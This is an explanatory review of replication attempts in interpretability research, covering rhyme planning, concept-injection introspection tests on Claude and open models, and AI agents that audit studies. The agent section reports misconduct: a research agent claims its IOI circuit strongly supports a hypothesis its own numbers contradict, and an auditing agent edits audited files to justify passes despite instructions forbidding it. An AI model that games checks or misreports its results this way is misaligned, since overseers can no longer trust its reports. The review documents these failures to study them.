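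Jacopin reran Maar and colleagues' method on three models and found that steering sometimes reduced rhyming and sometimes increased it. But he used one fixed layer about 80% of the way through each model, while Maar and colleagues had searched all layers and found that steering at the last word usually works best in the lower ones. His rerun is therefore weak evidence for or against their main result.

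Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, came closest to Anthropic's method. They used ordinary transcoders, one per layer, to draw attribution graphs for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their code needs a graphics card with at least 40 GB of memory and takes about a day to run on a fast card. Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper.

They define a plan as something that causes the model to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and also shapes the words that lead up to that word or concept (backward planning). They found both in a simple task. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B activated features for "accountant", and these made it write "an" instead of "a". Switching such features off hurt its performance on words that need "an".

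Couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Without steering, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But when Hanna and Ameisen kept steering and asked for only the last word, the new rhyme appeared no more often after a line written under steering than after the original line, so the changes to the words in between had not made it more likely.

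Their graphs suggest why. Towards the end of the second line, features that signal the approaching end become active, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. This is closer to improvisation than to the planning reported in Claude. In a few graphs, features for a specific word did become active slightly early, before short phrases such as "in the night". Jacopin overstates this work by citing it as a reproduction of rhyme planning, since Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan little when they complete couplets.

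The two teams disagree about whether small models write towards a rhyme, but they ran different tests. Maar and colleagues compared ordinary completions with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written under steering helps a model that they are still steering. A weak tendency could show up in the first test but not the second. Running both tests on the same Qwen3 lines would show whether that explains the disagreement.

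### What a null on an open model says about a closed one

How much a null result should count against the original claim depends on how likely the null was if the claim is true:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{null} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose someone puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of Claude planning at the line break. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that they expect a small open model to show no sign of planning there with probability 0.90 if the claim about Claude is true and 0.95 if it is false. In Ma and Rui's tests, 13 of 14 models showed no sign of it. One such result lowers the odds only to about 2.8 to 1. A hundred more from similar models would add little, because the models would all share the same reasons for failing.

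Model size alone can't explain which models show the effect. With the method held fixed, it appears in Gemma 3 between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But Llama-3.1 70B doesn't show it, and Gemma 2 9B does, at least under Maar and colleagues' steering. Something about how Google designed or trained the Gemma models probably matters. Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest model in which the whole result holds. That size may well differ between model families.

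Researchers could check the tools for faults by testing them on a model where the answer is already known. Gemma 3 27B is the obvious candidate, since patching shows that it uses the line break. If a transcoder for that model revealed no rhyme features at the line break, similar null results from other models couldn't be trusted. If it did reveal them, researchers could use the same model to compare protocols by checking whether Jacopin's search finds the same features as an attribution graph. They could also vary the steering strength, and Anthropic could help by publishing its own settings.

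None of these experiments could show that the original claim is wrong about Claude, and they don't test the 70% figure. So far they have limited how widely the claim applies, because most language models don't rely on the line break to rhyme and there is little evidence that they plan specific words. Testing the claim about Claude and the 70% figure requires access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not another transcoder. Anthropic could patch the line break and the last word of the first line, as Ma and Rui did with five pairs of prompts, and count the rhymes. If patching the line break left Claude's rhymes unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence against the original claim than any null result on an open model.

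## Introspection in Claude, retried on open models

Jack Lindsey, the first author of Anthropic's rhyme study, later reported that closed Claude models can sometimes accurately describe what is happening in their own activations. Outsiders could retry this experiment more easily than the rhyme study because it needs no transcoder, only a direction to add to the activations and a question for the model. Several groups have repeated it on open models and reached different conclusions, partly because they counted different things as a success.

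A model's remarks about its own workings are normally weak evidence, because the model could be imitating the many people in its training data who describe their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's activations himself, so he knew what an accurate report would contain.

### How concept injection works

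Lindsey calls the method concept injection. To find a direction for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and stored the residual stream at one layer, just before the answer began. He then subtracted the average of the same measurement for other words:

$$v_{bread} = a_{bread} - \text{mean}(a_{other\ words})$$

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common. During the test, he added the direction to the residual stream at the same layer, with a chosen strength α:

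$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{bread}$$

He did this at every token from just before the question to the end of the model's answer, using 50 randomly selected words. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and the tested model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a steered model may start writing about the concept and then infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one late-layer example, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

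Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey chose these settings using the same kind of trials he scored, which probably inflated the score a little. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one.

Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no". Random directions worked only at much greater strength, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

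The scoring rules differ from Lindsey's definition of introspection, which requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state by a route that does not run through the model's own text. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state, not from a mere impulse to say "bread". Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence that this last condition is met, and most of the later criticism concerns it.

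### Four hundred trials without a success

An independent researcher retried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, the closest open match to Opus they could find, and reported the result in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. To save money, they rented eight data-centre graphics cards and ran the model with its weights reduced to 8 bits.

The researcher injected two concepts, love and text in capital letters, at layer 84 of 126, using five strengths and two prompt wordings, with 20 trials for each combination. None of the 400 injection trials met all four criteria, and none of the 80 controls produced a false positive. Weak injections left the text coherent but had no visible effect on its content. Strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of gibberish, such as long runs of the word "caps". A finer search over strengths and three other layers (70, 90 and 100)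 also found no successes.

If every trial had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of 400 failures would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075$$

On that assumption, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.75%. But Lindsey's 20% success rate is for the best strength, while the 400 trials cover five strengths, some too weak and others too strong. If only one strength was suitable, only 80 trials count and the limit rises to 3.7%, still far below 20%.

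The small number of concepts is a more serious weakness. Two hundred trials with "love" give almost no information about "bread". If the model could report half of all concepts, two concepts picked at random would both fail a quarter of the time. With 95% confidence, two failures rule out only that more than 78% of concepts work (1 − √0.05). Success rates do vary widely between concepts in at least one open model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, and for 258 of them the model reported an injection in fewer than 32% of trials.

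The researcher also mentions the reduced precision and a possible difference in the injection code as reasons the result might be wrong. A model known to pass would have helped to rule out a fault in the code. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test of open models that includes one, trained by other researchers to detect steering. The measure of success there is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

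where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations. The trained model scored 5.15, which is what 99.5% hits and 0.5% false alarms would give.

### The same Llama model at an earlier layer

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher, and Kyle Mahowald, a linguist, had already tested Llama 3.1 405B with far more concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and eight layers, with 26,272 injection trials in the main analysis. They also tested Qwen3-235B, another large open model. They scored detection, which only requires the model to report an injection, separately from naming the concept.

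Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of trials at layer 30 and 4.3% at layer 70. It reported an injection and named the concept, or something related to it, in 12.9% of trials at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. It did not report an injection in any of the 50 control trials. These rates leave out incoherent answers, and the grader accepted loosely related words, so the 12.9% is not directly comparable with Claude's 20%.

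The choice of layer may therefore explain much of the null result. The researcher had picked layer 84 to match the best depth in Claude, but the best layer Lederman and Mahowald tried in Llama was only about a quarter of the way through the model. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6% of the time. Complete failure would be more likely under Lindsey's stricter criteria and with many answers being gibberish, so the two results hardly conflict. The null result is probably right for the layers it covers, but "does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B" is too broad a conclusion.

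The researcher had tentatively suggested that the ability comes from Anthropic's own training methods at the scale of its largest models. The work by Macar and colleagues counts against this. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes that work as a study of Anthropic's models, but it used only open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, with others including Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Lindsey co-authored the Macar study, so he helped produce a version of his own result that outsiders can check.

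At one moderate strength, Gemma reported 10.8% of injections and also named the concept in 4.6%, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues suspected that safety training suppresses such reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation direction linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, naming to 24.1%, and false positives to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to the model, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it. They treat this as evidence of a hidden ability, although training the vector may have created some of it.

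OLMo's developers publish snapshots from each stage of training, so the team could look for when the ability appears. After a stage in which the model learned to imitate good answers, false alarms were more common than detections. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), detection exceeded false alarms by 9.8 points. Before any such training, Gemma said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. The ability therefore requires some training after the initial stage, but not Anthropic's training specifically.

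Macar and colleagues also used transcoders to trace how Gemma arrives at its answer. By default, features in later layers push it to say "no". An injection activates other features soon after it enters, and these suppress the "no" features. Naming the concept depends mostly on different components in later layers. In 23.3% of the 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, Gemma reported an injection both when they added the difference between the two concepts and when they subtracted it. A single direction for "yes" can't explain the whole effect, because then the opposite of a successful direction should never work.

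### A signal that sampled answers miss

All the results so far depend on the text a model writes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead read the probability of "yes" directly from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model.

The team also changed the timing, steering the model only while it read the first exchange of a conversation. They then switched the steering off and asked the model whether there had been an injection. A transformer stores values for each token it reads, which attention heads can look up later, so any evidence of the injection had to come from those stored values.

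With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. A researcher sampling answers would need about 39,000 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. But when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

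The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B, in trials where the models denied an injection.

To test whether the signal carries the content of the injection, the team gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts to choose from. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, the choice read from the values at layer 62 matched the injected concept 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Random noise could not produce this pattern. Overall, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a maximum of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

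The effect of the prompt is harder to interpret. The highest accuracy in detecting injections, 84%, came from a vague question combined with meaningless filler text of the same length as the explanatory document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so explaining the mechanism can't be what generally raises accuracy. The injection also shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, it shifted these answers more than the answers about injection.

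### Detecting an anomaly without its content

Lederman and Mahowald accept that their models detect injections, but argue from the models' wrong guesses that the models do not detect which concept was injected. A model with partial access to the concept should sometimes mistake it for a similar one, such as snow for frost. Instead, Qwen named "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. They propose that the model registers that something is unusual, then guesses, and that the steering sometimes pushes the guess to the right word.

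The timing fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones appeared after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. This drop was clear only for injections at layers 50 to 90. Stopping the steering made no significant difference to naming at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer with the most detections, so the experiment doesn't show that correct names there depend on continued steering.

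Lederman and Mahowald's controls also exposed a problem with detection itself. They showed Qwen a transcript of a researcher asking another model about injected thoughts, and asked whether that model had received one. Nothing in the transcript could reveal the answer. When they steered Qwen, at many layers it said "yes" about the other model about as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these other answers, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still regard some of those reports as genuine.

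An earlier version of the paper interpreted the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence that Qwen had "direct access" to its own states. The researchers then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. They ran a few extra prompts on the same open model and found that a prompt of the same length about Qwen itself also lowered its detection rate. After that, they were no longer confident in their interpretation.

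Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also question what detection shows. In Lindsey's test, "my activations were changed" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a "yes" can't show which one the model is responding to. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept: "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X."

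When given only two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, and Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude had. But both also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. They may have done so because neither answer fit, so the test that adds a third answer, manipulation through the text, is more informative. On that test, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the one with three answers.

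Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test is not enough to show that a model can introspect, though they don't rule out that the models can. They add that passing their own test would not be enough either, because a model could learn to recognise the signature of an injection without representing its own states in any richer sense.

In a related check, Lindsey had injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models could both repeat the sentence and pick out the injected concept at rates well above chance. This shows that they do not simply confuse the injection with the text, but the text in his test was not written to imitate an injection.

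### Whether injection only weakens a confident "no"

A simpler explanation is that an injection disrupts the model and makes all its answers less certain. Since the normal answer to Lindsey's question is "no", any loss of certainty would look like detection. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this on 14 open models from five families.

The post's author measures the gap *D* between the logits for "yes" and "no", which is negative when the model favours "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴰ). Suppose an injection adds 4 to the gap on two questions. For "Is the Earth flat?", it might rise from −10 to −6, and the probability of "yes" would go from 0.005% to 0.25%. For the question about injected thoughts, it might rise from −2 to +2, and the probability would jump from 12% to 88%. Lindsey's control counted "yes"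 answers, so it would have missed the first shift, although both are the same size. The author therefore compares the shifts directly:

$$\text{score} = (D_{injected} - D_{normal})_{detection} - (D_{injected} - D_{normal})_{factual}$$

A score above zero means that injection affects answers to the question about injection more than answers to the factual ones. The average over all models was 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163), but scores ranged from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. The average is evidence against a general ability in open models, but weak evidence about any one model.

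Across questions, injection tended to shrink the gap towards zero, whether it started positive or negative, as the explanation predicts. The author then reversed the question, asking whether a trial was a control, so that lost certainty and genuine detection would both push the answer towards "no". The results were mixed, and in some models they fitted neither explanation.

Other studies disagree about how far the explanation applies. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models the shifts on detection and factual questions were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, with a correlation of 0.999. It adds that a model as large as Claude Opus 4 might not have this problem. In Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald found that injection at most layers either left answers to factual questions unchanged or pushed them further towards "no".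 The explanation may therefore hold for many small models but not for some large ones.

The post's other main experiment tested whether models can identify which concept was injected. The author injected a concept, such as "masquerades", and asked about either that concept or a different one, such as "oceans". A model that can identify the injected concept should say "yes" more often when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. The author argues that models name the right concept in the usual test because the steering is still active and makes that word more likely, an effect the author calls concept leakage.

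Pearson-Vogel or a co-worker replied in the comments that their experiment avoids leakage because the steering ends before the question. That is a strong point against the simplest form of leakage, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that traces of the injection can remain in the stored values and make a concept more likely without the model recognizing that it was injected.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measures leakage in models that handle images as well as text. It compares how often a model names the injected concept when asked about its thoughts with how often it does so under steering alone. Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts, and it reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, below its 8.7% rate under steering alone. On this evidence, leakage does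 not explain all of Gemma's naming, while the smaller Qwen model fits Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which a model detects an injection without identifying the concept.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure

The results look less contradictory next to what each team counted.

| Study and model | What counts | With injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Meets all four criteria | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
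| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Meets all four criteria | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | Reports an injection | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| The same trials | Also names the concept or a related one | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same trials | Also names the concept | 4.6% | 0% |
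| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |

In the same trials, the success rate falls by more than half when the model must also name the injected concept correctly, so a score of zero on this stricter test is compatible with frequent detection. Measuring the probability of an answer can reveal an effect that almost never appears in the model's output, but this probability also changes when the model becomes less certain in general, so the test needs factual questions as a control. Choosing the concept from a list is easier than recalling it freely, because the model's tendency to say "apple" no longer interferes.

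The same model can pass or fail depending on the test. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the same model their explanatory document and read its probabilities, its accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Singh and colleagues' three-answer test and the mismatched concepts in *Introspection or entropy?* use different measures, but both suggest that open models mostly respond to something unusual, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the results. The evidence for access to content comes from fewer models and depends more on the prompt.

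### The tests that need Claude

As with rhyme planning, researchers can't use open models to check the original figure, here 20%. Lederman and Mahowald thank Lindsey for discussions, and Singh and colleagues thank him for feedback, but neither team could run its controls on the models he tested.

Anthropic could run the mismatch test on Opus 4.1 by injecting "oceans" and asking about "masquerades". If Claude said "yes" as often as when the concepts matched, its detections would not depend on the content. Lindsey also left the steering on while Claude answered, so leakage could have supplied some of the correct names. Requiring Claude to report a detection before naming the concept does not prevent this, because the steering continues after "yes". Anthropic could repeat the original trials, turn the steering off at the end of the question, and count how many concepts Claude still names correctly.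 It could also publish the shifts in Claude's logits on the factual questions, for which Lindsey reported only the answers.

If Claude still detected injected thoughts but no longer named them correctly, it would closely resemble Qwen and Llama in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments. The 20% figure would then be a poor measure of how often Claude identifies its own states. Lindsey's broader claim could still be true, because he allows that a model may represent only one property of an injected thought, such as that it is unusual in its context.

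## Checking many studies at once with AI agents

Researchers retested most of the claims discussed so far because they suspected a problem or wanted to know how far a striking result extends, so these cases can't show how often interpretability research goes wrong. An audit applies one procedure to a whole set of studies, whether or not anyone doubts them. This takes a lot of work, so some researchers have given it to AI agents, language models that can write code, run it and choose their next step from the results.

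Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an auditing agent called MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They tried it on interpretability because the field's claims usually name a mechanism and an intervention that others can test.

### What MechEvalAgent receives and checks

Peer reviewers often read only the paper. MechEvalAgent also receives the code, the data, a walkthrough of the code and a plan that states the goal, hypothesis and intended method. Human researchers seldom publish such a plan, so for their studies Bai and colleagues took the goal, claims and methods from the paper.

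The agent then works through a checklist on which every item is either a pass or a fail.

| Part of the audit | What the agent does | One item on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compares the plan, code, results and conclusions | Key results come with error bars or another measure of uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then repeats the study | The new results are within 5% of the original ones |
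| Generalization | Tries the finding on a new model and new data, and any new method on a similar task | The finding holds for at least one example in a new model |

To repeat a study, the agent starts a fresh session with the plan and code but not the report, because it might otherwise copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. A second agent compares the two sets of results and looks for information that could only have come from outside the repository. The test of generalization is easier to pass because the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough.

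### Twenty outputs by agents and ten by people

Bai and colleagues audited 30 research outputs, 20 of which were produced by an AI agent. Ten of those 20 were attempts to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten outputs were human-written public repositories for interpretability studies, including the one for ROME.

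Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, using the same checklist, with one judge per output. They took 2.2 hours on average, or 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for the agents' work and about an hour for a human-written repository.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the judges on 86.4% of checklist items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. It caught 67 of the 87 issues the judges found and reported 51 others that they had not. When Bai and colleagues let it read the files but not run the code, or read only the final report, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and it gave studies failing marks too readily.

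The clearest failures came from the research agents. One tried to replicate the IOI circuit and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, compared with 87% for the original circuit, which means the agent's circuit slightly favored the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent remembered the published conclusion and repeated it.

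Another research agent looked for the circuit that lets a model recognize unanswerable questions. Removing the circuit it proposed had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. If the circuit were important, the ratio should have been well above 1. In both cases, the human judge also objected that the justification was insufficient, but only MechEvalAgent pointed to the number that contradicted the claim.

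In a third case, the judge found nothing wrong. A research agent studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, and MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not report this. That was careless, but the choice made its result look worse, so there is no sign that the agent inflated its score.

Bai and colleagues describe a different kind of problem in human repositories. One repository, for a study of how to erase a concept from a model, lacked the code for two of the published tests. In another, a notebook would not open because its file was missing closing brackets. These faults stop an outsider from checking part of a study, but they don't show that any published number is wrong.

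The human judges also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. A research agent had reported that one neuron contributed +0.13 to performance across a multilingual task, but a judge noticed that the figure came from translation alone.

### Why a 90% failure rate is not an error rate

Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures sound worse than they are, because a long checklist gives every study many chances to fail. If a study had a 20% chance of failing each of ten independent items, the chance of at least one failure would be

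$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The scoring rule adds to this, because Bai and colleagues ran every audit three times and passed an item only if it passed all three. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, the item would fail overall about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

Some failures are also trivial. A block of code that crashes counts as a failure, although research agents often fixed the error in the next block. Code that repeats an earlier computation can also count as a failure. The judges were more tolerant of repetition than MechEvalAgent, and agreed with it on that item in only 30 to 40% of cases.

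The share of items passed is more informative. Human repositories passed 78.9% of items, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their work on open questions. The gap was much wider for the item on error bars and other measures of uncertainty, which six of the ten human repositories and none of the agents' outputs passed.

The study's closest estimate of an error rate for human work is four failures in ten, but this counts missing statistics, not false results. Even if the ten human studies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. They were not a random sample, and David Bau co-wrote seven of them, including the ROME paper, so the rate reflects one laboratory's habits as much as the field's.

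### Agreement with judges is not accuracy

The 51 extra issues are useful only if they are real. The judges rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that most of the assessments are sound. But the judges had helped write the paper, and they rated only one of the three runs, so some of the issues may come from unrated runs. The count is also uncertain, because an appendix gives an average of 4.57 extra issues per project, which would make about 137 in total, and the paper does not explain the difference.

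Bai and colleagues report that in early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was auditing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes changed code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Stricter instructions nearly stopped the edits, and the team also restricted the agent's access to files and monitored changes.

High agreement with people would not prove the assessments correct, even if the judges were independent, because people can be wrong about which studies will hold up. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems designed to predict experts' assessments of whether a research claim would replicate. The systems' predictions matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not.

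### Published findings as an answer key

Researchers could instead test an agent on problems with published answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six published circuit analyses and found that the answers were a poor standard. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in a circuit and had to work out what each one does, using attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

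The agent's explanations often matched, though seldom perfectly. It ran an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments per component, using the results of each round to design the next. Yet it scored about the same as a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues then found three problems with the comparison.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous token" head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label describes a real tendency, but an agent could reasonably decline to use it and would lose marks for doing so.

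A larger case involved a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The original study labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object and retrieve it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. Some of the other heads may contribute in another way, but a single label doesn't describe the whole group well.

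In the comparison, both systems also received the same credit for the same final description, regardless of how they reached it. The agent wrote new prompts to test its ideas, for example by replacing the people in an IOI sentence with companies, while the simpler system could not test its ideas.

The third problem was that Claude had memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed attention heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude had mostly used its own terms and given no sign of recognizing the task, so a reader of its reports would not have noticed the memorization. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it didn't know the published result but guessed a mechanism broadly similar to it.

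To find out how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{real result} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled result}$$

Claude's accuracy changed little at low noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The noise should have made little difference if Claude had only been reciting the IOI paper, so Claude must have used the evidence as well as any memory of the paper. The stable scores at lower noise are ambiguous, because Claude may have remembered the answer or still been able to see the pattern.

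These findings are relevant to the ten replications in Bai and colleagues' sample because both studies cover the IOI, greater-than and acronym circuits. A research agent that knows the published answer can report success without evidence, as the agent with the −4.2% circuit seems to have done. Hiding the report from MechEvalAgent does not remove what its underlying model learned in training, but comparing the numbers with the conclusion still exposed the research agent's failure.

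### Grouping heads without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends (*KQ*) and, separately, those that determine what it writes (*OV*). The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's predictions:

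$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{JSD_{KQ}} + \sqrt{JSD_{OV}}\right)$$

*JSD*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the next token move and is zero if they stay the same.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let *a* be its average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

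$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For example, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score over all the heads in each circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
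| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups, including the box-tracking groups whose labels had looked doubtful, scored higher than random ones on every circuit, so they reflect something real in the models. The agent's best run scored higher than the published groups on three circuits, but this is less impressive because the researchers picked the best of 15 runs using the same score, and the acronym circuit has only eight heads to group.

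The measure covers only attention heads and grades only how an agent groups them, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly could describe every group wrongly without losing a point. The measure also doesn't solve the memory problem, since an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, better than the real agent's best run. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say it doesn't fix all the problems they found.

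### A count for human-written papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give counts for papers written by people, but people also did the auditing, and they counted missing statements rather than wrong results. They checked whether papers stated what economists call identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal conclusion. A patching study, for example, has to assume that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail.

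One coder examined ten well-known papers, including the original IOI study. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and another three partly did so. The paper by Makelov and colleagues was one of the two that did not do this.

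Two coders then judged 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. They saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would not appear, so this result is weak evidence that the papers lack one. The coders also found that 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of the missing assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa on this question was only 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

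Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that their counts do not estimate how common the practice is. The coding may also need checking, since their paper describes the IOI study as patching 10 attention heads, but the circuit in that study has 26. A paper's conclusions can also be right even if it leaves an assumption unstated.

### From flagged studies to an error rate

To turn an audit into an error rate, researchers need to know how often the audit itself is wrong. Let *e* be the share of studies with a serious error, *s* the share of those that the audit flags, and *f* the share of sound studies that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged, *q*, is then *se* + *f*(1 − *e*), which gives

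$$e = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

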